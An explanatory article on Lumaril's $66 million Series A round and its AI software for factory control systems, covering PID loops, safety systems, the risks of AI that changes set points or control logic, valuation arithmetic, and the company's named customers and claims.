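# Lumaril's $66 million Series A and the use of AI in factory control systems

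## How a factory's control system works

Lumaril, a US startup that makes artificial intelligence software for factories, raised $66 million in a funding round led by the investor Elad Gil, according to reports in November 2026. The software connects to factories' existing control systems, and Lumaril says it changes both the settings and the programs that run the equipment.

The uses of such a connection, and the damage it can cause, depend on how a control system divides up the work. A plastics extruder is a convenient example. Its turning screw pushes plastic pellets along a hot barrel, melts them, and forces the melt out through a shaped opening, called the die, as pipe, sheet or film.

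### From the sensor to the screen

A thermocouple, a temperature sensor in the wall of the barrel, produces a small voltage that varies with temperature. A wire carries the voltage to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment by fixed rules. The PLC converts the voltage to a number, runs its program, and adjusts the equipment, for example by sending more current to a heater, opening a valve slightly further, or slowing a motor slightly. It repeats this cycle many times a second.

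The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, describes the control loop, the basic unit of operational technology (the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment). In a control loop, a sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target (the set point) and works out a correction, and an actuator (the valve, switch or motor) applies it.

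The temperature reading also goes to the operator's screen and to the historian. The operator is the worker who watches the process and adjusts its settings, and can type in a new set point on that screen. The historian is a database that stores time-stamped readings from the plant's controllers and sensors. A modern line generates sensor readings every 100 milliseconds, according to *Factry* (2026), a product note from Wiley Industry News. At that rate, a single sensor produces 864,000 readings a day. Some plants therefore keep all the readings next to the machine and send a less detailed version to the company's main database. Bacidore's *Machine-level historian upgrades to model context protocol* describes a device from the firm Real Time Automation that works this way.

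The loop can normally run without the screen or the historian. If the operator's screen goes dark, the PLC can keep holding the barrel at its last set point.

### Holding 200 degrees

Most loops use the same arithmetic. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97 percent used proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. The standard formula has one term for each word in the name:

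u = kp·e + ki·∫e dt + kd·(de/dt)

The error e is the set point minus the reading. The output u is whatever the controller adjusts, here heater power. An engineer tunes the three constants kp, ki and kd, called gains, for each loop. The proportional term responds to the current error, the integral term to the error that has built up so far, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing, which serves as a short-range forecast.

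Suppose a barrel heater has a set point of 200 degrees Celsius and a reading of 194, so e is 6. With an invented kp of 4 percent of full heater power per degree, the proportional term is 24 percent. If the barrel has averaged 5 degrees too cold for the past 100 seconds, the accumulated error is 500 degree-seconds, and a ki of 0.05, also invented, makes the integral term 25 percent. The barrel is warming by 0.2 degrees a second, so the error is shrinking at that rate, and an invented kd of 20 makes the derivative term −4 percent. The controller sets the heater to 24 + 25 − 4 = 45 percent of full power, then repeats the calculation moments later with a new reading.

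The integral term brings the barrel all the way to 200 degrees. At 200 the proportional term is zero, but the barrel still loses heat to the room and might need 30 percent power to stay there. With the proportional term alone, this heater would settle about 7 degrees low, where the remaining error produces just enough power to hold the temperature steady. The integral term keeps growing while any error remains, so the loop can settle only when the error is zero. Åström and Murray prove this, assuming only that the loop does settle.

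Higher gains shrink the error faster, up to a point. In one process that Åström and Murray simulate, raising the proportional gain from 1 to 5 cuts the leftover error from 50 percent of the requested change to 17 percent, but a gain of 8 makes the loop unstable. The derivative term amplifies sensor noise, so many engineers leave it out. Of the controllers on more than 100 power-plant boiler units in Guangdong, 94.4 percent used only the proportional and integral terms. Temperature loops are a typical case where the derivative term helps, because their sensors produce little noise.

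Nothing in the formula bears on whether 200 degrees is a good target.

### Set points, control logic and the safety system

People usually choose the target, or set point. Control loops cycle every few milliseconds to every few minutes, while an operator may leave a set point alone for a whole shift and then change it because a new batch of pellets is melting badly. In larger plants, a supervisory computer can also send set points to the loops. Åström and Murray describe advanced control systems in general as having these layers, with high-level controllers sending set points to PID controllers that remain directly connected to sensors and actuators. Software that chooses set points can therefore be added above the loops without changing them.

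Control logic is the program inside the controller that decides how equipment responds to sensor readings. Engineers write it, often in a graphical language that resembles a wiring diagram. It contains the PID loops and many simpler rules. On an extruder, one rule might keep the screw motor off until every part of the barrel has been above 170 degrees for twenty minutes, since a screw that turns against solid plastic can break. Another might reject any temperature set point above 240 degrees. Engineers value this code because it is predictable. In Automation World's *Designing Workflows that Link the PLC, Unified Namespaces and AI* (2025), Dan Malyszko, an executive at the control-systems firm Malisko Engineering, argues that when the program calls for a valve to close, it closes every time.

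Plants with dangerous processes add a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic, and valves or breakers, and it brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. NIST says these systems are typically used in chemical, refinery and nuclear processes. An extrusion line may have simpler interlocks, such as a switch that cuts the motor when someone opens a guard. The safety system is often independent so that a fault in the ordinary controls cannot disable it. Designers used to keep the two physically apart, though some newer products let them exchange data.

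A safety system can also cause an expensive shutdown by responding correctly to bad data. In 2008, a Windows computer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia rebooted after a software update, which reset data in the control system. The safety systems interpreted the missing data as a drop in the cooling-water reservoirs and shut the plant down for 48 hours. Safety systems also won't stop a production line that is making scrap if there is no danger.

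### Why one setting moves the others

Even a small extruder has several set points. The laboratory machine in *Rheology for Wood Plastic Composite Extrusion Part 2*, a 2026 experiment, had six: the temperatures of four barrel zones (180 to 190 degrees), the temperature of the die (190 degrees), and the speed of the screw, which the researchers ran at 30, 50 and 70 turns a minute. They measured throughput, the amount a plant processes or makes per unit of time, by weighing what came out of the die over timed intervals. Extruder throughput is usually given in kilograms per hour.

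When an operator speeds up the screw to increase throughput, the screw also works the plastic harder, and friction within the melt heats it. *The Impact of Reprocessing with a Quad Screw Extruder*, a 2022 paper, describes an experiment with polypropylene in which every melt temperature was above the machine's 230-degree setting and rose linearly with screw speed. The barrel loops can respond by cutting heater power. But a sensor in the barrel wall measures the wall's temperature, so a loop can hold its set point while the plastic runs hotter.

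A faster screw also tends to raise the pressure by pushing more plastic into the die, while hotter plastic tends to lower it by flowing more easily. In the polypropylene experiment, the pressure at the head of the machine fell as the screw sped up. Extrusion pressures are high. *Application of Network Analysis to Flow Systems with Alternating Wave Channels* (2020) gives 250 bar for one polyethylene and 150 bar for one polypropylene as characteristic of pipe and film extrusion.

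All of this affects product quality. Film makers inflate a tube of melted plastic into a thin-walled bubble. *Structural Defects and Processing Limitations for Polymer Film Blowing Applications*, a 2025 review, reports that when the screw runs too fast, the melt becomes too fluid, the bubble wobbles, and the film comes out uneven and loses clarity. When the screw runs too slowly, the plastic melts poorly. The review's guideline is 40 to 70 percent of the machine's top screw speed, a range wide enough that an operator can still choose the wrong speed within it.

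Yield is the share of the material fed in that leaves as saleable product, and it can fall as throughput rises. Suppose a film line takes in 500 kilograms of material an hour at a yield of 96 percent, which makes 480 kilograms of good film. The operator then speeds the line up by 10 percent, to 550 kilograms an hour, but the film's thickness starts to vary and yield drops to 86 percent. The line now makes only 473 kilograms of good film an hour.

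The best combination of settings also differs from one machine to the next. Plastics Technology's *Mission (Nearly) Impossible* lists barrel wear, the placement of temperature sensors and the temperature of the incoming plastic among the many things that shift melt temperature, and warns that any figure is an estimate without extensive data on the exact extruder. According to *Determination of Correlations between Melt Quality and the Screw Performance Index* (2023), operators often choose screw speed and barrel temperatures by hand, and better choices can sometimes raise throughput at the same quality. AI could help find those choices, but the same paper notes that changing the settings does not remove the limit a badly designed extruder places on output.

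### Four degrees of AI connection

AI connected to a control system can read data, give advice, change set points, or change control logic. Each successive role removes a safeguard that could stop a mistake from reaching the machine.

Software that only reads data is now easy to install. The historian that Bacidore describes supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to tell a language model what tools are available and how to use them. An engineer can ask why the line stopped at three in the morning, and the model can query the stored readings. Slides from the industrial software company AVEVA (2026) show a similar design, with MCP gateways between a language model and a plant's control systems and historians. The usual mistake with read-only software is a wrong answer. For example, the model might attribute a fault to a heater when a worn barrel caused it, and someone could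 lose an afternoon as a result.

Even reading data can cause harm, because some industrial equipment malfunctions when it receives unexpected network traffic. NIST describes a ping sweep, a routine check for which devices are on a network, that caused a nine-foot robotic arm on standby to swing around 180 degrees. Another sweep froze a system in a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 2006, staff had to shut down a reactor by hand after PLCs stopped responding, and later tests showed that the devices crashed under heavy traffic. An AI agent that queries a controller directly could plausibly cause the same problems, so there is good reason to give it the historian's copy of the data instead.

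In advisory mode, the AI recommends a setting and a person decides whether to apply it. Malyszko favors this arrangement in an Automation World article, with operators validating each suggestion before it reaches the PLC. A bad recommendation has no effect until someone accepts it, so the protection depends on that person's knowledge and attention. An operator with thirty years on the line will probably ignore advice to speed up a screw in a worn barrel. A new hire may follow it, and after two hundred sound suggestions either of them might accept the next one without checking it.

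Direct control means that the AI changes settings itself, within limits that people set. If the control logic rejects any setting above 240 degrees, it does so whether the setting comes from the AI or an operator. But the AI can still choose a poor setting within the limits, and a PID loop will hold it as steadily as a good one. Software that makes the same error on every line in a plant could produce a large amount of cloudy film before anyone checks a sample. Alarms might not sound, because every reading could be within its permitted range.

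Lumaril says its automation "directly adjusts PLC set points" and "updates control logic". Changing control logic is riskier because the limits are part of the logic. A faulty edit to the extruder's program could delete the rule about the 170-degree warm-up, and nobody would notice until the next cold start, perhaps weeks later. NIST warns that unauthorized changes to a controller's instructions, alarm thresholds or commands can damage equipment, cause premature shutdowns or environmental incidents, and disable controls. NIST is describing attacks, but a PLC will also carry out changes made by mistake. At NASA, a security patch and reboot stopped a large engineering oven from running. A fire broke out and destroyed spacecraft hardware, and nobody discovered it for three and a half hours because the reboot had also interfered with the alarm.

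AI is already entering this layer. CERN openlab's *Industrial Edge-Cloud and AI-based Agents*, a project at the European physics laboratory, includes agents that generate source code in PLC languages. *Unlock optimization potential even more easily with advanced AI functions* (2025), from the controller maker Beckhoff, describes AI models that run in real time on the machine controller, as part of the PLC code.

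Writing code is a separate step from loading it onto a running machine, and most of the available safeguards apply between the two. AVEVA's slides show agents working in sandboxes, copies of a system where they can test a change and undo it. Malyszko says no AI should, on its own, alter a safety interlock or send unvalidated code to a controller. The advice to test changes before using them is older than these products. After a gasoline pipeline failed in Bellingham, Washington, in 1999 and three people died, US investigators found that the control system had performed so poorly that staff could not see the problem developing. One of their key recommendations was to test changes to the system's database offline first.

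## The $66 million round and what the valuation means

The new round valued Lumaril at $400 million, according to press reports. A November 1, 2026, article on the news site Implicator drew on the company's launch post and a Wall Street Journal report. Elad Gil led the round, and a lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms with the company. Felicis, Koch Disruptive Technologies, Pax Ventures, Lux Capital and General Catalyst also took part.

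The round is a Series A. Young companies that do not yet earn enough to pay for their own growth usually sell new shares in a sequence of rounds, starting with a small seed round, followed by Series A, Series B and so on. Seed money typically pays for a first version of the product, and Series A money for hiring and wider sales. Series A rounds vary widely in size. Mirendil (2026), which makes tools for AI research, announced a Series A of $1 billion on November 12, about fifteen times as large as Lumaril's.

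Lux Capital and General Catalyst had co-led Lumaril's seed round. Lux's page on the company dates the firm's investment to 2025, which suggests the seed round took place that year. The page doesn't list an amount, and part of it is still placeholder text.

### Pre-money and post-money

A valuation in a funding round is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. The pre-money valuation counts only the shares that existed before the round. The post-money valuation adds the new shares, so it exceeds the pre-money figure by the amount raised. The investors' stake is the amount raised divided by the post-money valuation.

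The $400 million could be either figure. Suppose, to make the arithmetic concrete, that Lumaril had 10 million shares before the round.

| | If $400 million is post-money | If $400 million is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new money | $334 million | $400 million |
| Value after the new money | $400 million | $466 million |
| Price per share | $33.40 | $40.00 |
| New shares | 1.98 million | 1.65 million |
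| New shares as part of the whole | 16.5% | 14.2% |

The number of existing shares is invented. A different number would change only the price per share and the number of new shares, not the percentages.

If the valuation is post-money, a founder who held 30 percent of the company before the round would hold about 25.1 percent afterward, worth about $100 million. If it is pre-money, the founder would hold about 25.8 percent, worth about $120 million. Startups often publicize the post-money figure because it is bigger, so 16.5 percent is probably the better guess for the share sold in the round.

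No one has offered to buy the whole company at either figure. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which let them recover their money before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold for a low price. Suppose the new investors have that protection and a buyer later pays $100 million for Lumaril. Their preferred shares would return the full $66 million, leaving $34 million for everyone else, whereas a plain 16.5 percent stake would return $16.5 million. An ordinary share is therefore worth less than a preferred one, but the headline valuation counts every share at the preferred price.

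### What the investors bring

Gil's website describes a career in consumer internet companies. He started Google's mobile team, co-founded Mixer Labs, which Twitter bought, and then was a vice president at Twitter while it grew from 90 people to 1,500. He also co-founded Color Health and wrote a book on high-growth companies. The site lists him as an investor in or adviser to several dozen businesses, including Airbnb, Figma, Stripe and the AI companies Harvey, Mistral and Perplexity.

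A few of the companies on Gil's list work with physical equipment. Samsara sells sensors and software for vehicle fleets, and Applied Intuition makes autonomy software for trucks, mines and farms. Lux has backed Applied Intuition since 2017, so two of Lumaril's investors have some history with software that controls heavy machines. Still, Gil's record is mainly evidence that he can pick and advise fast-growing companies, and it has little bearing on whether a model can choose a better screw speed for an extruder.

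The choice of lead investor matters when interpreting the price. Lux and General Catalyst already held shares from the seed round, and a high Series A price raises the value of those shares on paper, whereas an investor buying in for the first time wants a low price. If Gil had no earlier stake in Lumaril, the company negotiated the $400 million valuation with someone who had a reason to push it down.

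Of the investors, Koch Disruptive Technologies has the clearest link to factories. It is the venture arm of Koch, Inc., a private company in Wichita, Kansas, whose businesses include oil refining, fertilizer and the paper maker Georgia-Pacific. These industries rely heavily on control loops, so Koch's plants contain many of the set points that Lumaril wants its software to adjust.

That makes Koch a plausible route to customers, but its investment doesn't commit it to buying the product. The people who run a venture fund can buy shares without asking a refinery manager to connect anything to a live process. The manager takes a different risk, because a bad set point could lose the plant a day's production. Koch is largely family-owned, which could help. Rafael Quintanilla, the chief executive of the industrial AI startup Arrakis, says family-controlled businesses have been his most receptive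 customers because they think long term and can push a project through from the top. He was talking about Europe, though, and he has a product to sell.

If Koch does become a customer, its plants may buy Lumaril's software partly because Koch owns a stake in the company. Repeat orders after a trial, or a sale to one of Koch's competitors, would be stronger evidence of demand than a first order from Koch.

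Like Koch, the engineering company KBR has invested in this kind of software. KBR, which licenses process technology to refineries and chemical plants, led a $20 million round for the London startup Applied Computing in July 2026. *Applied Computing raises $20m to build a foundation model for the refinery* (Dina, 2026) describes a model that combines sensor readings over time with physics and language. Applied Computing says that plants operate using less than 8 percent of the data they collect.

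### Other rounds in 2026

Arrakis is the most useful comparison on price, because Quintanilla specified that its valuation was post-money. *Arrakis, betting AI's biggest payoff is in industrial sectors not office work* (Kahn, 2026) reports a $30 million Series A in July at $140 million, after a $7.5 million seed round. The new investors therefore got 21.4 percent of the company, paying $1.4 million for each percent. If Lumaril's valuation was also post-money, its investors paid $4 million for each percent. Had they paid $66 million for a 21.4 percent stake, Lumaril's valuation would have been about $308 million.

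Arrakis was seven months old at the time, with about 15 employees and five customers. It also starts further from the machines. Quintanilla says the company always begins at a customer's headquarters and moves to field operations later. For a shipping company, its engineers rebuilt a spreadsheet the staff already used so that AI filled in the data and managers could see cash flow daily instead of monthly. An error in that spreadsheet could mislead the finance department but would not overheat a barrel. Investors may have valued Lumaril more highly because they think direct access to equipment is worth more, or simply because its business was more advanced, but the two valuations alone do not show which.

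Limitless Labs, a two-year-old company in Tel Aviv, raised a $20 million Series A in June, which brought its total funding to $27.3 million. Dell Technologies Capital and Square Peg led the round. The company's software writes programs for computer-controlled metal-cutting machines. Dina (2026) explains in *Limitless Labs raises $20M to bring AI to the factory floor* that a customer supplies a 3D design file, and the software picks the cutting tools, puts the operations in order and produces a ready-to-run program. The company says this cuts programming time by up to half.

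Limitless, like Lumaril, produces instructions that machines carry out. But a machinist can check a cutting program before the first cut, and the program describes one part with a known shape. A continuous process such as extrusion has no pause for such a check, and software that adjusts it has to respond to conditions as they change.

Foundry Robotics raised $100 million, more than Lumaril, and plans to spend it very differently. AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) describes a San Francisco company, founded in 2026, that uses robots, AI and manufacturing software to produce complex electromechanical hardware. Foundry has raised $119 million in total. A hardware maker has to pay for robots, floor space and materials before it can ship anything, whereas Lumaril's customers already own the equipment. Part of the gap between the two rounds could therefore come from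 Foundry's greater need for capital, even if investors find the two companies equally promising.

Foundry and Lumaril are also making opposite bets about how factories will change. The Information's *Foundry Raises $100 Million for Autonomous Factories* argues that large companies have gotten more out of AI agents by redesigning their processes from scratch than by automating the old ones, and that manufacturers are starting to find the same with robots. If that is right, software that tunes an existing line captures only part of the possible gain. But a plant with a working line can try Lumaril's software without first writing off its machinery.

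Bedrock Robotics, though in another industry, is a closer match for that approach. It converts existing construction equipment into machines that operate themselves, and it raised $600 million in the last week of October. AlleyWatch counted 27 notable US rounds that week, worth $2.7 billion in total. The average was $100 million, or about $81 million without Bedrock. By the standards of late 2026, a $66 million round is substantial but not remarkable.

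### The valuation as evidence

A valuation reflects what investors think a company might become, weighted by how likely they think that is. An investor could therefore sensibly invest at a $400 million valuation in a company they expect to fail. Suppose an investor sees a one-in-ten chance that Lumaril will someday be worth $8 billion and a nine-in-ten chance that it will be worth nothing. A 16.5 percent stake would be worth $1.32 billion if the company succeeds. One-tenth of that is $132 million, twice the $66 million the stake cost. The probabilities are invented, and the example leaves out the years of waiting and the later rounds that would shrink the stake.

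The same example shows how much growth could be needed to justify such a price. If buyers paid ten times annual revenue, a company worth $8 billion would need revenue of $800 million a year, or 800 plants paying $1 million each. A company whose software works well on three production lines could still be a bad investment at this price, for instance if every new plant needed months of custom engineering.

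Before a round of this size, investors can usually ask for contracts, trial results and access to customers, which the public doesn't have. The lead investor's willingness to pay is a sign that nothing in those records was bad enough to stop the deal. That sign deserves less weight if the records played little part in the decision, and the other rounds of 2026 suggest that this can happen.

Sonali de Rycker of the venture firm Accel, which led the seed round for Arrakis, told Kahn that she was betting on the founder as much as on the market. She knew Quintanilla from his time as a vice president at Accel. Sail Research, which builds a platform for running AI agents that work for hours at a time, is a similar case. Fortune (2026) reports that Aditya Naganath, a partner at Kleiner Perkins, had spent months developing a theory that such agents would be the next wave of AI, and believed that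 nobody had built the systems to run them, before he met Sail's founder. Six months after they first talked, Sail came out of stealth with $80 million in seed and Series A funding at a $450 million valuation.

Lumaril's valuation is much closer to that of Sail, which sells computing infrastructure and has no connection to factories, than to that of Arrakis. Investors may have priced Lumaril partly as an AI company in a year when demand for AI companies was high. Such a valuation can fall when that demand falls, even if the software works as well as before.

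A plant manager needs different evidence. For a film line, the manager would want to compare the output of good film with the software running to an estimate of what the line would have made without it, over the same weeks and with the same material. The manager would also want to know how often the software chose a bad setting and what happened next. A share price contains none of this information, and an investor can make money without it by selling to a more optimistic investor later.

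The round does matter to customers in one way, because it affects how long Lumaril can stay in business. If the company employed 100 people at a full cost of $250,000 each a year, both invented figures, $66 million would cover a little over two and a half years with no revenue. A factory that lets a supplier's software edit its control logic will need that supplier for as long as the edits are in use, since its own engineers may not know why the program changed.

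## What Lumaril says its software does

Lux Capital, one of Lumaril's investors, lists Ben Duffield and Mark Elliot as the people behind the company. They have named two customers: Ultra-Poly, a plastic recycler, and The Arthur Companies, which stores, cleans and ships grain. Lumaril has not published an account of what its software does at either company.

The founders may have met at Palantir, the data software company. A Mark Elliot and a Benjamin Duffield are both credited on a Palantir patent from December 2021 on delivering digital assets over a network. Patent Leaderboard's *Mark Elliot* lists seven patents for that Elliot in 2021, on subjects such as releasing software to chosen groups of users and keeping a service running when part of it fails. Lumaril doesn't appear in the patent list, but the two names are unlikely to appear together by coincidence. If these are the same people,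 they know how to keep software running reliably across many sites, which would help a company that wants to update controllers in many plants, though it wouldn't give them experience of running an extruder.

### Recycled plastic and grain

Ultra-Poly turns scrap into pellets that other manufacturers melt and shape. *Validated innovation*, a summer 2023 profile in Recycling Today, describes a company with 220 employees, five plants in Pennsylvania and capacity for 320 million pounds of plastic. Its headquarters site has ten extrusion lines, plus a twin-screw line that mixes in additives more evenly.

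The scrap includes farm film, lumber wrap, the millimeter-thick pads that line the ground around gas wells, and car bumpers from about 150 repair shops. Ultra-Poly says it is virtually impossible to sort the bumpers by carmaker during collection, and some arrive with metal clips, wiring or grilles made of a different plastic. Because the scrap varies so much, a barrel temperature that suits one load can be wrong for the next, and an operator or a program has to keep adjusting it.

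Ultra-Poly had already automated some of this. By 2023 it had written its own process control algorithms, and Kevin Cronin, a vice president, said its machinery was twice as automated as before. One improvement was to feed material by weight instead of volume. If a load of film scrap weighs 10 percent less per liter than the last one, a feeder that measures volume will put 10 percent less plastic into the screw. A feeder that weighs the material corrects for the difference without any AI. A fair test of Lumaril's software at Ultra-Poly would count only the gains beyond those from these controls.

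About 40 percent of Ultra-Poly's volume is toll processing, in which it charges a fee to turn another company's scrap into pellets. The scrap's owner might keep much of the benefit of a higher yield on that work, depending on the contract. Higher throughput would help Ultra-Poly directly, because it could do more paid work on the same line.

David LaFiura, the company's president, told Recycling Today that it spends as little as possible on a new project until it has checked the process, the economics and the market. It would probably try Lumaril's software on a line or two first, so its presence on a customer list doesn't mean that the software runs in all five plants.

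The Arthur Companies dates from 1906 and runs grain and agronomy businesses in North Dakota and Idaho. It bought Thresher Artisan Wheat in 2021, according to *The Arthur Companies* (2026), a page by Bushel, which supplies the company with software. A directory entry from the company also lists fertilizer and trading businesses and a partnership with Anchor Ingredients, a food-ingredients company.

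The Arthur Companies' job advertisement *Operations Technician Grain Elevator/Conditioning Plant* gives a better idea of what there is to automate. The technician, based in Groveland, Idaho, weighs trucks and railcars, loads grain into the correct bins, runs the cleaning and blending equipment, and takes samples to check quality. The technician also drives a loader to clean out the bins, greases bearings, and tests the hazard monitoring system's sensors.

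Better control could make money for a grain plant that blends wheat, though nothing public shows that Lumaril's software does this job. In an invented example, a plant has an order for 300 tonnes of wheat with at least 12 percent protein, and two bins that hold wheat at 11 and 14 percent. A blend of exactly 12 percent needs 100 tonnes of the higher-protein wheat. An operator who can't measure the blend continuously might aim for 12.3 percent to be safe, which takes 130 tonnes. If software could hold the blend closer to 12 percent, the plant could save up to 30 tonnes of the higher-protein wheat and sell it at a higher price.

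### From connection to adjustment

According to Lumaril's launch post, the software first connects to the plant's controls, then builds a continuous model of the plant, learns from its best operators, and makes adjustments as materials, weather or equipment change.

Lux Capital says the system runs deep learning models, a kind of AI that finds patterns in large amounts of data, on "event-based data". An event is a time-stamped record of something that happened, such as a motor tripping, a new bale entering the feeder, or an operator lowering a set point. A historian may show that zone three of the barrel was at 190 degrees all night, and event records add what the operator changed when the material got worse.

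Lumaril has not published the design of its model. The general form of such a model is simple:

y = f(u, c)

Here y stands for the result the plant wants, such as kilograms of good pellets per hour, u for the settings someone can change, such as screw speed, and c for the conditions nobody chose, such as damp scrap or a worn screw. The program estimates f from past data, then looks for the u that gives the highest predicted y under current conditions, within fixed limits. If rain wets the scrap, c changes, and the best u may change too. "Continuous" presumably means the software keeps re-estimating f as the equipment ages.

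Estimating f from a plant's own records is hard because operators change the settings in response to the conditions. Suppose operators run dry scrap at 60 turns a minute and reject 3 percent of the pellets. When the scrap is damp, they slow the screw to 45 turns so that moisture has time to escape, and they reject 8 percent. Damp scrap would give 12 percent rejects at 60 turns, so operators don't run it that fast. A model fitted only to speeds and rejects will associate faster running with fewer rejects and recommend 60 turns on a damp day, which would raise rejects from 8 to 12 percent.

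Engineers have two standard remedies. They can measure the missing condition, here the moisture, or they can deliberately change the screw speed while the material stays the same and observe the effect. Such tests reduce production somewhat. Lumaril's plan to add sensors fits the first remedy.

Lumaril says on its website that it supplements a plant's instruments with "commodity visual and audio sensing", meaning ordinary cameras and microphones. A camera above a conveyor might detect wet, dark or dirty scrap before it reaches the screw. A microphone might pick up a bearing that has started to grind, or metal rattling in a shredder. Experienced operators use these signs too, but a PLC can't detect them without the right sensor.

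Cheap sensors also introduce new errors. Dust can cover a lens, and a new lamp can make every bale look lighter. An operator can check the bale if the camera only issues a warning, but if the software changes the screw speed based on the image, a dirty lens can cause bad pellets.

Lumaril also says its software learns from the best operators, and promises on its site that "every operator is your best operator". In a hypothetical plant where three shifts average 480, 460 and 430 kilograms of good pellets an hour, the overall average is about 457. Bringing every shift up to 480 would raise output by about 5 percent without anyone discovering a better way to run the line. But the best shift may owe part of its lead to cleaner scrap, or to maintenance staff who work only during the day, and software can't copy those advantages by changing set points.

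Lumaril also makes a bigger claim on its site, that "every run is your best run". A plant's best run probably combined good settings with good luck, such as a uniform load and a newly serviced machine, so better settings alone would not usually match it.

### Monocle

Lumaril also offers a free product, Monocle, which it describes as an "AI-enabled PLC historian". The AI presumably lets staff ask questions about the stored readings in ordinary language, or points out unusual patterns.

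A plant can try Monocle without letting Lumaril's software change anything. But if the new historian collects its readings by polling the controllers itself, the plant's engineers should check that older devices can handle the extra traffic.

Offering Monocle for free makes commercial sense. Building a model of a plant requires a long record of how the plant behaves, and a customer that has run Monocle for six months may already have one. Lumaril would then have less work before it could offer the paid product, and the customer would have seen whether the readings were accurate. A plant considering Monocle should ask whether its data leaves the site and whether Lumaril can use it to train models for other customers.

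### How far the software reaches

The public descriptions of Lumaril's main product differ in how much control they give it.

| Description | Date | What the software does | Degree of connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux Capital's page | Undated, 2025 or later | Makes "near-real-time operational decisions" | Advice or direct control |
| Website text | Undated | Adjusts PLC set points | Direct control |
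| Website text | Undated | Updates control logic | Changes to control logic |
| Website text | Undated | Coordinates labor | Closest to advice |
| Launch post | By November 1, 2026 | Makes real-time adjustments | Probably direct control |

Only the website text mentions control logic, and its origin is less certain than that of the other descriptions. It is written in the company's voice, but it appears on a free web hosting address, where anyone can publish a page and developers often post drafts. The text is probably Lumaril's own, since it emphasizes operators and direct connection to the controls, as the other descriptions do. But it could be an early version of the company's pitch, so the current product may not edit control logic.

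The launch post's phrase "real-time adjustments" could mean several things. To a control engineer, a real-time system must respond before a fixed deadline, as a PLC does many times a second. Software that picks a new barrel temperature when the scrap changes doesn't need that speed, because the PID loop controls the heater from moment to moment. A response within a few minutes would often be fast enough, and Lux's phrase "near-real-time" describes such a product better.

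Coordinating labor doesn't quite fit any of the four degrees, because the instruction goes to a person. The technician in Groveland might get a message to take a sample from bin six before loading the next railcar. The technician can refuse or ask why, as with any advice, but a message from a manager's system carries some authority. A badly timed instruction could hurt a worker who has to clean out a bin by hand, and a limit on set points in the PLC wouldn't prevent that.

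The website names manufacturing, chemicals, biologics, and oil and gas as target sectors. The consequences of a mistake would vary greatly by sector. At a recycler, a bad setting may produce pellets that the plant can melt again. Biologics are drugs made with living cells, and their manufacturers must show regulators that the process is under control, so software that changes the process as it runs would face much more scrutiny. Neither of the two named customers is a drug maker or an oil company.

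### Retiring operators

Lumaril argues, in part, that experienced operators are retiring faster than plants can replace them. If so, software that preserves their skill becomes more valuable every year.

Employment totals are a poor test of this claim. If two operators retire and aren't replaced, a plant's employment falls by two whether it couldn't find replacements or didn't need them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey collects production workers' hours, but that group is much broader than the people who can tune a difficult line. A direct test would need the numbers of process operators who retired, process operators who were hired, and operator jobs that plants tried and failed to fill.

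Factory output is an indirect check on whether a shortage of skilled people is holding back production. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026), published on October 16, shows that US factory output rose 1.1 percent in the year to September. Output rose 6.9 percent for machinery and 9.5 percent for computers and electronics. A shortage of skilled people did not stop those industries from growing quickly, though it may have made growth more expensive. Their work also differs from running an extruder or a chemical reactor.

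Lumaril doesn't need the strong version of the claim to be true, because a plant can replace every retiree and still lose skill. If ten operators average 18 years' experience and two with 35 years each retire, replacing them with beginners keeps the headcount at ten but cuts the average to 11 years. The effect on the plant depends on how much of the lost experience affected output and how long a beginner takes to acquire it, and national statistics can't measure either.

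### Idle capacity

The other premise is that US factories have a lot of unused capacity. Federal Reserve figures support this in the literal sense. Factories ran at 75.9 percent of capacity in September 2026, leaving 24.1 percent idle. The October figures were little different. EconoTimes' *U.S. Industrial Production Falls 0.4% Despite Factory Gains* (2026) reports that factory output rose 0.3 percent and that industry as a whole, which also includes mining and utilities, ran at 76.4 percent of capacity.

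Most of that idle capacity is normal, however. Manufacturers used an average of 78.2 percent of their capacity from 1972 to 2025, so factories were only 2.3 points below average. A return to the average would raise output by about 3 percent. Even a return to 85.5 percent, the high of 1988–89, would raise it by less than 13 percent.

Demand seems to explain much of the rate's rise and fall. The rate dropped to 63.4 percent in 2009, when customers cut back during a deep recession. More recently, motor vehicle output grew at an annual rate of 37.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026, shrank at an annual rate of 10.3 percent in the third, and fell 5.4 percent in September alone. Weak sales, parts shortages and plant closures can all cause such swings, but a workforce's skill changes much more slowly.

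Cronin told Recycling Today that doing both toll work and its own production lets Ultra-Poly shift capacity between them as the market changes. LaFiura's rule is never to add resources ahead of need. For a company like this, an idle line may just mean there are no orders for what it makes.

But the Fed's statistic measures something different from the unused potential that Lumaril describes. Lumaril's website refers to plants whose yield and throughput fall short of "true capacity". The Fed defines capacity as the most that a plant could keep producing on a realistic schedule, allowing for normal downtime and assuming that it can get the inputs it needs. The Fed relies partly on a Census Bureau survey of plants, and a manager who believes that a line can make 500 kilograms an hour will report it as full when it makes 500. If better settings could raise output to 550 kilograms, the extra 10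 percent would not appear in the official figures as idle capacity, because nobody at the plant knows about it.

The national rate therefore cannot confirm or refute Lumaril's claim about hidden potential, but it helps show which customers could use more throughput. If the line in this example has orders for only 380 kilograms an hour, it runs at 76 percent of its supposed capacity, close to the national figure. Raising its limit to 550 would earn the plant nothing until it found more buyers.

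A higher yield would still save money. To make 380 kilograms of good product an hour, the line needs about 396 kilograms of material at a 96 percent yield and about 388 at 98 percent. Over 6,000 hours a year, that saves roughly 48 tonnes, or $73,000 at an invented price of $1.50 a kilogram. The saving would be smaller at a plant that can melt and reuse its rejects, as a recycler often can.

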